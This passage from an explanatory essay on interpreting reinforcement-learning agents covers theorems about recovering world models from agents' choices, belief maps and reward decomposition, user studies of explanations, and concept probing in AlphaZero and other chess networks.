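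The checkmate depends on a white bishop on d3, and the pathway carried information about the squares this bishop controls and the squares an enemy rook on f7 defends. So BT4's computation included relevant facts. Lin and colleagues traced its failure to strongly favor the checkmate to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of White's pawn on g2. This fits their finding that BT4 strongly favored the checkmate once they removed an irrelevant white pawn.

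The pathways for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel, which may be how a network with a fixed number of layers can evaluate several moves at once. But most of these features describe what a piece can reach, attack or defend from where it stands, so they show that BT4 computes some immediate consequences of a move. Jenner and colleagues' interventions are better evidence of look-ahead over several moves.

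### What an agent with many goals must know

Researchers have to repeat experiments like these for every new network. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead proved a theorem that doesn't depend on an agent's design or training. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, the theorem shows that anyone can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

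The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent chooses actions to achieve a goal it is given, which can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

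The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but its failure rate, δ (delta), limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The same δ has to hold for every goal up to depth n.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be the estimate derived from the agent's choices. Then

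|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the expression under the root is 0.5/50 = 0.01, so the error is at most 0.1. Other values give these limits:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5,001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes goals about a hundred times as deep. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one on goals of depth 501 must still encode fairly accurate probabilities. In the last row, the error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself, so a capable agent may encode almost no information about rare events.

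### Asking either-or questions

The proof gives a method for extracting the probabilities. Take the junction again, where the box at B holds a prize with probability 0.7. Suppose someone refills the box after each opening, with the same odds, and the agent can walk around freely. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- go north first, then open the box at B 25 times and find at most k prizes
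- go south first, then open the same box 25 times and find more than k prizes

The agent cannot influence how many prizes it finds. It can only pick the more likely result, and its first step shows which one it picked. The depth is 51 because each attempt counts as two sub-goals (opening the box and getting the required result) and the first step adds one more.

We then repeat the question with different values of k. The chance of at most 17 prizes is 48.8%, so a perfect agent goes south when k is 17. The chance of at most 18 is 65.9%, so it goes north when k is 18. We subtract a half from the value at which the agent switches and divide by the number of attempts, which gives (18 − 0.5)/25 = 0.7. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, since with 25 attempts the possible estimates are 0.04 apart. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate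 less accurate.

This method needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when nobody can inspect the network. But the theorem assumes an agent that always answers well. The right answer to each question depends on the odds, as the choice between tickets A and C depended on the cell's final value, so such an agent must reflect the odds somehow. Assuming that it exists comes close to assuming the conclusion. Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that people can measure an agent's competence but would otherwise have to take its world model on trust. That's reasonable, but few agents have had to show competence at goals like these.

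An experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At a depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method may work under weaker assumptions than the proof requires. However, these agents had learned a world model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

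### Agents with one goal

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that learns to maximise one fixed reward. If the Q-learning agent at the junction has accurate values, it goes north whenever 0.9 × 10 × P is greater than 5.4, or P is above 0.6. If it goes north, an observer who knows the payoffs can conclude that P is above 0.6, but can't tell whether it is 0.7 or 0.95. Watching it choose again wouldn't help, because the agent has only one goal and will make the same choice.

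Chess networks also have a single goal, so the theorem doesn't establish whether Leela encodes a world model. Evidence that it does has to come from experiments like those by Jenner and colleagues. An assistant that follows many different instructions is closer to the agent in the theorem, but it rarely sees the full state of its environment. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what such an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't see.

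Having many goals isn't enough either. Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns agents whose goals must each be met on the next step. To act perfectly, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is. If north and south offer the same chance of success, either choice is right whether the chance is 1% or 99%. They proved that no method can narrow down a transition probability from this agent's choices. The same gap between ranking actions and forecasting their results appeared in Feng and Zhong's circuit problem.

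Even where the first theorem applies, it shows only that the policy encodes a world model, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use that model to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" loosely, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. An agent might have no component that predicts the next state, even though an outsider could compile a complete list of next-state probabilities by asking it enough questions.

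### Knowledge in pieces

Keeping the failure rate below a single limit for every goal becomes hard as goals get deeper. Suppose an agent is 90% as likely as the best possible agent to succeed at a task. If a goal requires 50 such successes in a row, and the attempts are independent, the agent is less than 1% as likely as the best agent to achieve it. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that act on the current state and goal. Unless such an agent is optimal, its failure rate will exceed any given limit below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal.

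They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their questions are similar to Richens and colleagues', but they compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1. If the agent makes n attempts at the transition and its failure rate on these questions is δ, below 0.5, the error in the estimate is at most

[ 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ] / (1 − 2δ)

With 25 attempts and no failures, the new bound is 1/52, or about 0.02. This is much tighter than the first theorem's general bound, but the comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Richens and colleagues also derived a bound that shrinks faster for agents that rarely fail. Part of the new bound also stays fixed however many attempts are made. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the new bound never falls below about 0.026, while Richens and colleagues' bound keeps shrinking as goals get deeper.

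In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions their method had certified, and the agent reached both by nearly the shortest path. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with a learned model, so this experiment doesn't test model-free agents.

To certify an agent's knowledge, someone has to check its answers against the true probability, or against a good estimate from a simulator or past records. The method can therefore show where an agent's knowledge is reliable, but only for probabilities that people already know or can estimate another way.

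Lu and colleagues also proved that an observer can't avoid this problem by assuming the agent is competent. If an agent performs badly on some set of goals, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would be good. For example, the agent at the junction keeps walking north for a while after someone removes the prize. An observer who assumed its choices were well informed would conclude that the prize was still there.

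### The rules still have to be run

A world model in this sense gives the probabilities for one step. For Rule 110, a complete model is a table of eight entries, and an agent that encoded it perfectly would still have to run every step to predict later states.

The either-or questions don't test this kind of prediction. They repeatedly return the agent to the same state and ask about the same single step. An agent can answer them if its choices reflect how often each result occurs, without working out where a long chain of different steps leads. If an agent reliably achieves goals that depend on such a chain, some process must have accounted for the whole chain, either in training or at the moment of choice. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit, expecting reliable performance on long tasks only where an agent can feasibly learn the dynamics and plan with them.

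Extracting a model also takes many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per question, finding the switching point for each probability takes about five questions if each one halves the remaining range, so the whole model takes about 10,000. A computer can handle that many, but backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ states, which is far too many for this method.

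Small errors in the extracted model can also compound when someone runs it forward. Suppose a plan works only if 20 steps in a row succeed, and each step has a true success probability of 0.9. The plan works about 12% of the time. If the extracted probabilities are 0.88, an error of only 0.02 per step, the forecast for the whole plan falls to about 8%.

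## What does a learned value reveal about the future behind it?

An agent trained for one goal can't answer Richens and colleagues' either-or questions, so a reviewer who wants to know what future it expects may have little evidence except its action values. Each value estimates a total of future rewards, and many different futures can produce the same total.

### Two futures with the same value

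Yau and colleagues show this with a small example. An agent chooses between up and down, earns nothing, and then chooses between up and down again:

| First choice | Reward for then going up | Reward for then going down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 |
| Down | 1 | 2 |

There is no discounting, so an agent that has learned the best values scores both first actions at 2. Someone who sees only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method can reliably recover the expected future from the values once training is over. This includes training a second program to guess an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

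The problem can arise even without a tie between two policies. At the junction, going north is worth 6.3 because the box at B gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.7. The value would be the same if the box always gave 7, or if it gave 20 half the time and -6 the other half. A reviewer might well approve one of these arrangements and reject another.

In other ways, the theorem covers less than its wording suggests. It is stated for any problem with more than one optimal policy, but the proof is a single example, so it shows only that recovery can fail. If two doors lead into the same room, for instance, there are two best policies, and both lead to the same future. Even in the up-and-down example, a reviewer who has the whole table and knows the rules can work out what the agent will do. After the agent goes up, its value is 2 for going up again and 1 for the other action, so it will go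 up again.

Yau and colleagues also do not consider the network's internal computation, so their theorem is compatible with evidence that probes can decode later moves from a chess network's activations.

### Running the policy forward

With a simulator, a reviewer can let the agent act and watch what happens. This takes as much computation as the process itself. If the process is irreducible, the reviewer has to go through every step that the agent skipped by using a learned value. If chance is involved, one run isn't enough.

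The simulated future may also differ from the outcomes the agent learned from. Yau and colleagues list several possible causes, including chance, a change in the environment after training, biases in the learning method, and training on unrepresentative stored experience. If someone removes the prize at B after training, a simulation correctly shows the agent walking north to an empty box, but it doesn't show that the agent goes there because of its earlier wins.

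They found another mismatch in cartpole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulation has no randomness, so every run from the same start is identical. But the agent sees each situation only as one of 162 coarse categories, so many slightly different situations look the same to it. Its learned expectations are therefore spread over many futures, even though the simulation produces only one.

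### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future while the agent is learning. For each action in each state, the belief map H lists every state-action pair that might follow, with the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit it. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the matching part of the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

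Here 1(s, a) is a map that is 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state. This is the Q-learning update with a visit counter in place of the reward.

The method assumes that each entry has a fixed reward, so at the junction we have to count "win at B" and "empty box at B" separately. Take the agent from the first section, with a learning rate of 0.5. Its first win puts 0.5 under "win at B" in the map for opening that box. The second walk north passes on part of this, so the map for "north" now has 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 under "win at B". Multiplying by the prize of 10 gives 2.25, which is exactly the Q-value the agent had at that point. With accurate values, the maps are:

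| | Walk | Win at B | Empty box at B | Box at C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | |
| Map for north | 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Map for south | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

A reviewer can now see that north, unlike south, has an uncertain outcome. Dividing the two entries for B by the discount factor of 0.9 gives the probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

Yau and colleagues prove that if both tables start at zero, multiplying the map by the rewards gives the Q-value throughout training. The product and the Q-value are equal at first because both are zero. They stay equal because each update mixes old and new entries in the same proportions in both tables and uses the same next action, and multiplying the visit counter by the rewards gives the reward just received. A map that starts with random numbers won't match at first, though it still converges.

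The method was tried on a simplified blackjack in which the player can only hit (take a card) or stick. States for going bust, winning, tying and losing were added to fix the reward for each entry. When the player holds 10 and the dealer shows 7, the map for hitting shows that the agent expects to keep taking cards until it has a high total. The map peaks at 20 because so many cards count as ten.

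The most useful comparison is between a well-trained agent and one that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded steps. The second agent sticks too early because it gives too much weight to going bust, as its map for hitting with a total of 7 shows. One card can't take a player from 7 to over 21, so the excess weight must come from what the agent expects of later draws. A forward simulation would not show this learned pessimism because it would deal cards at the real odds.

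### Belief maps for larger problems

A belief map is much bigger than the table of values it explains. Yau and colleagues also used a taxi task with 500 states and 6 actions, which has 3,000 Q-values. A full map has 3,000 entries for each Q-value, or 9 million in total. For larger problems, a second neural network has to estimate the map.

The guarantee fails for neural networks. They start with random weights, so the map and the values don't match before training begins, and the first step of the proof doesn't hold. The later steps don't hold either, because adjusting a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, and the two networks change in different ways. In cartpole, the value network has 4 inputs and 2 outputs, while the belief network has 162 inputs and 648 outputs. Yau and colleagues found that the resulting maps still looked sensible, though they were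 fuzzier in the taxi task. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute to the agent an intention it never had, and even to blame the wrong party after an accident.

A reviewer can multiply the map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A mismatch means there is an error, but the map may still be wrong when the two agree, because different maps can produce the same total. Entries with no reward don't affect the total, so if a delivery robot earns its only reward at the customer's door, this check would never detect wrong streets in its map.

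Tracking only features that matter to people would shrink the map. Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts, so that a chess program's move could be explained as leading to a pinned knight. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the user names types of state in advance and compares Q-values split by type. In *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), the robot learns only one extra quantity, the probability of success, alongside its Q-values. These versions are more practical, but someone has to decide before training which features a reviewer will ask about.

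### Order and timing

Each entry in a belief map adds up visits at all later times. *SR-Reward* (2025) writes the same kind of sum for states alone:

M(s, s′) = Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s′ after t steps, having started in s)

Suppose a robot has to charge its battery and cross a bridge. Without discounting, the map shows one visit to each place whichever the robot does first, although crossing first might leave it stranded on the bridge. If the route is certain, discounting shows the order, because later visits count for less. If the route is uncertain and the discount is 0.9 per step, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit in two steps (0.9 × 0.9) or a 90% chance of a visit on the next step (0.9 probability × 0.9 discount).

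A map also doesn't record which events happen together. If two alarms each go off half the time, at fixed moments, the map is the same whether they always go off together or never do. That difference could matter a lot to someone reviewing a safety system.

A reviewer who can also read the maps for later states can recover some of this. If the robot charges first, the map for the charging point includes the bridge, but the map for the bridge doesn't include the charging point. Given a complete and exact set of maps, M, the reviewer can calculate every one-step probability under the agent's policy. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P is the table of those probabilities and I is the identity matrix. Rearranging it gives P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. But the reviewer would then have to run P forward to see a sequence of events,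 which the map was supposed to make unnecessary.

Newer methods keep the timing by learning a separate forecast for each step. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split by time step, they are:

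- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Although the total reward is the same before discounting, the agent prefers the coins because they arrive sooner. Each list adds up to its Q-value, but nobody can recover the list from the Q-value.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) forecasts events in the same way. Its example is a taxi that can run out of fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. A belief map would show an expected visit to the petrol station, but the step-by-step forecast also shows when the visit is likely. It doesn't show which events occur together, because the method forecasts each step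 separately.

### The successor representation

Belief maps closely resemble the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. It also records the discounted number of future visits to each state, and multiplying it by the rewards gives the value. Dayan wanted to help agents learn, but Yau and colleagues wanted to explain agents, so they tied each update of the belief map to the update of the Q-value, including the choice of next action.

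Keeping visits and rewards separate makes it easier to respond to some changes. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) notes that the agent can relearn whichever one changes and keep the other. Suppose we remove the prize at the junction and set the reward for "win at B" to zero. Multiplying visits by rewards again gives north a value of 0, and the agent goes south at once. The Q-learning agent in the first section had to walk north twice more before it changed direction.

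If someone blocks the road to B instead, the visits are wrong and the agent has to relearn them. The visits also depend on how the agent behaves. In a small grid from *Predictive representations* (2024), the entry for one square on the way to the goal is 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest route. A nearby square has an entry of 5.97 when the agent moves at random, because the agent keeps returning to it.

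This limits what a new list of rewards can reveal. Suppose B has a second box that was always empty in training, so the agent learned to ignore it. If we now put a prize of 100 in it, the map for "north" still shows no visits to the box, so the recomputed value of going north doesn't change.

### Splitting the reward into parts

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits the score by type of reward instead of by state. In a simulated moon landing, for example, it separates the penalties for crashing and using fuel, the bonus for landing, and several smaller rewards that guide the agent during training. The agent learns a Q-value for each type, and these Q-values add up to the ordinary Q-value. A reviewer can then compare two actions type by type, usually in a bar chart.

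The chart is hard to read when there are many types, so the paper also defines a short version, which gives the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose action X is better than Y by 5 on speed, 4 on fuel and 1 on comfort, but worse by 6 on safety. Speed alone doesn't outweigh safety, but speed and fuel add up to 9, so the short version includes those two and leaves out comfort. It also includes safety, because that disadvantage is why speed alone isn't enough.

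The parts of a learned value have to be based on the same future. An earlier method trained each part as if the agent would go on to maximise that part alone. In one of Juozapaitis and colleagues' tests, an agent trained this way stood just below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its "gold" part was based on later collecting some gold bars, and its "treasure" part was based on later collecting the treasure. Taking the treasure ends the game, so walking into the wall appeared to keep both rewards available. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action that is best overall, and they prove that this method converges to the correct parts when the values are stored in a table.

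In the moon-landing task, splitting the learned value by type of reward showed that the training rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The split also revealed positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this error to the software that adjusted the weights.

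Reward decomposition requires a reward with meaningful parts. A chess program that earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has only one type of reward, so there is nothing to split. In Yau and colleagues' up-and-down example, decomposition would help only if the two rewards of 2 were of different types.

### Testing explanations on people

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people without training in AI. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple war game. One group saw only the game, one also saw reward bars, one also saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a value), and one saw the game with both. Afterwards, they described how the agent made decisions. People who saw reward bars gave better descriptions than those who didn't, but only the group with both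 explanations did significantly better than the group with neither.

The bars also revealed a mistake in the values. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random while exploring, so it had learned to expect penalties for this, even though it now did so only when it had no other option. Only eight participants noticed the mistake. All eight had seen the reward bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

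The explanations were less helpful for predicting the agent's next move. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some people in the group with both said there was too much information, and that group ran out of time more often than the other three combined.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added concrete futures. Their participants had to work out which of two rewards mattered more to a simulated driver. Some saw reward bars, some saw short videos of what followed the agent's chosen action and its second choice, and some saw both. The scores are the average share of correct answers:

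| What participants saw | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Example drives only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In the second study, everyone tried all three explanations and always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped. Practice can't explain the first study's results, because each person saw only one kind of explanation. But participants in the second study didn't like the combination, and 26 of the 49 ranked it last.

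*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that reward decomposition helped people judge agents' preferences in two environments. Adding selected clips of the agents' behaviour brought no overall improvement.

The most recent of these studies is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). Towers, Du and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify the goal from each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

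| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward forecasts worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life, where accuracy was 50.5%. Only that agent had negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs. Accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Participants were generally overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation didn't predict how often they were right. A reviewer's feeling that they understand the agent is therefore poor evidence that the explanation worked.

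None of these studies tested belief maps, and Yau and colleagues didn't try theirs on users. Belief maps would be harder to test because they mostly describe the steps toward an agent's final goal. Researchers know the final goal because they chose the agent's reward, but *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says its authors know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goals. That leaves no agreed right answer about those steps to compare with a participant's answer.

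### When the map is wrong too

A belief map is also a form of amortization. The agent learns it from the same steps as the Q-value and with the same bootstrapping, so the map goes out of date in the same way. When the prize disappears from B, the map for "north" still has 0.63 under "win at B", and this entry falls only when the Q-value does.

This makes the map useful for finding out why a value is wrong. A reviewer who knows that the prize has gone can see from the map that the value still includes it. Without that knowledge, the reviewer will find that the map and the value agree perfectly, and will need evidence from outside the agent, such as a look inside the box.

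A map or forecast that is learned separately can also be wrong where the value is right. Ruggeri and colleagues could check their taxi forecasts because the task was small enough to calculate the true probabilities. The average squared errors were at most about 0.0006, but some individual errors were large. Averaged across ten training runs, the largest error in an event's forecast probability was up to 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and up to 0.78 for actions it rejected. A reviewer who asks why the agent didn't do something else is relying on the forecasts for rejected actions.

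An accurate belief map can also be harder to compute than a good choice. In Feng and Zhong's circuit problem, the agent can act optimally by following a simple rule, but an exact belief map would have to include whether the agent reaches a state in which the output is 1, which requires solving the circuit.

For the ticket that pays if a cell of Rule 110 ends as 1, an agent that can't run the steps might learn a map that gives winning and losing about equal chances. The map would be wrong about this cell, but a reviewer could at least see that the agent was gambling.

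## Can a network's judgment be put into words?

Belief maps and reward bars, which someone has to plan for before training, give a reviewer numbers. But people who ask why an agent acted usually want a sentence, such as "it attacked because the king was exposed". Chess players can often give one for a move they chose at a glance, but it's less clear that any short sentence would correctly explain a trained network's choice.

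### Where the reason is stored

A network's judgment is distributed, which means no single weight or unit holds the reason for it. At the junction, anyone could point to the table entry that sent the agent north, but a chess network has no entry for each position. It passes a description of the board through layers containing millions of weights, and it uses the same weights to score every other position.

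A network can also use the same units for several concepts. Suppose two units have to represent three things that may be true of a position:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed king | 1 | 0 |
| Trapped rook | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Passed pawn | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If unit 1 is −0.5, the position could have a trapped rook or a passed pawn, so that unit can't be given a single label. To tell which concept is present, we use both units, multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in a concept's row and adding the results. The total is about 1 for the concept that is present and about −0.5 for the other two. Each concept is a particular mixture of units, which researchers call a direction. The method works only if few concepts are present at once. If all three are, the numbers cancel and both units are 0.

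This sharing of units is called superposition, and Lin and colleagues consider BT4's individual neurons uninterpretable because of it. The features they extracted are easier to label, but some cover only a small part of what their labels describe. One marks the square where BT4's most probable move starts, but is active in only 1.7% of the cases where it should be. They attribute gaps like this to splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of what people would describe as one thing.

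A judgment can be distributed unevenly across a network. In some puzzles, Jenner and colleagues could greatly reduce the probability of Leela's correct move by setting one attention weight to zero. But someone who knew only that weight's value would learn nothing about the checkmate Leela used it to find.

### Wolfram's stone wall

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram argues that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does. He accepts that anyone can trace the steps of its computation, but he doesn't expect a shorter account of why those steps give the right answer.

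Wolfram's reason is computational irreducibility. He thinks training rarely builds a mechanism out of meaningful parts. It makes small changes, keeps the ones that bring the output closer to the target, and ends up with a complicated computation that happens to work. If that computation is irreducible, nobody can summarise how it reaches its result. Wolfram compares it to a wall built from stones lying nearby, whose particular pattern can only be explained by which stones were there.

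To support this, Wolfram trained systems simple enough to draw. One was a grid of cells like a cellular automaton, except that each cell at each step followed either Rule 4 or Rule 146. The goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly flipped one of the rule choices at random and kept the flip unless it made the result worse. Different runs reached the goal with different solutions, most of which looked to Wolfram as if they just happened to work.

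Wolfram judged the solutions by looking at pictures, though, and something that looks random in a picture can still have a simple description. Rule 146 looks random, for example, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple summary of it. Wolfram also notes that a person can solve the 50-step problem neatly by putting Rule 146 in a single well-chosen place, but that random flips normally won't find this solution. So the task has an understandable solution that the program's search missed. A training method that favoured simple solutions might do better. Wolfram doubts it, because he expects that a system people can understand would necessarily lose much of its computing power, but his evidence for this comes from the same kind of small experiment.

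He also allows for partial explanations, but leaves open whether the pockets of reducibility in a trained network match anything people care about. Researchers can investigate the question, and chess is a good place to start because players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position.

### Causes, lessons and stories

A sentence that explains an agent's choice might be a true account of the cause, a useful lesson or just a plausible story. We can test a claimed cause by changing it and seeing whether the choice changes, and a lesson by teaching it to someone and seeing whether they do better. A story can be plausible just because it fits what the listener already believes.

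Just after someone removes the prize at B, the agent at the junction still goes north because its entry for north is higher than its entry for south. Lowering the entry for north from 6.3 to 5 would send it south. "It goes north because there's a prize at B" is a plausible explanation, but a false one. While the prize was still there, "go north" was a useful lesson for any visitor, although it explained nothing about the agent.

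### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so its training contained no human ideas about strategy. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for such ideas in its network.

The researchers treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and a more complex one scores how freely the pieces can move. They took some of these rules from Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written them by hand, and added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games to predict the number from one layer's activations. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training.

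The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part. They typically did much worse on the raw board and on a network with random weights, so AlphaZero's training had made the concepts easier to detect. Many of the concepts became detectable only after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from piece counts alone:

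v = tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + constant)

Each count is the player's number of pieces minus the opponent's, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The best-fitting weights were close to the values beginners learn, which make a queen worth about nine pawns.

This gives some support to a sentence like "AlphaZero rates this position highly because White is a rook ahead". But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not cause. For example, they could use probes to read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from AlphaZero's early layers, but that score had almost no weight in a formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluations. An explanation that mentioned imbalance would therefore be plausible but unsupported.

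Another result fits Wolfram's wall. In a famous opening, the Ruy Lopez, many experts consider two replies for Black equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and recorded how much probability each network gave them:

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

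A commentator could find good reasons for either move, but those reasons wouldn't explain why the second network strongly favoured the knight. The first network was trained the same way and strongly favoured the pawn, so the second network's preference is partly due to chance.

Human concepts also seem to fit a network's early layers better than its later ones. When McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into parts without using human concepts as a guide, most of the parts in the later layers remained unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a Transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. Reviewers most need words for the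 deeper layers, because those are closer to the final choice. Those layers may contain concepts that nobody has named, or familiar ones in a form the tests don't detect.

### Teaching grandmasters something new

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that human players don't have yet. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because any difference in what the two had learned must have arisen late in training.

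In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t steps of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among the directions that satisfy the inequality, the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice it needs some margin. Suppose three units have activations of 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 on the worse one. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the preferred line and 3 for the worse one, so it is a candidate. Comparisons with lines that branch off later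 help to eliminate candidates that passed by coincidence. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Most directions found like this are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, they tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

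Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked through puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then worked through new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
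| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

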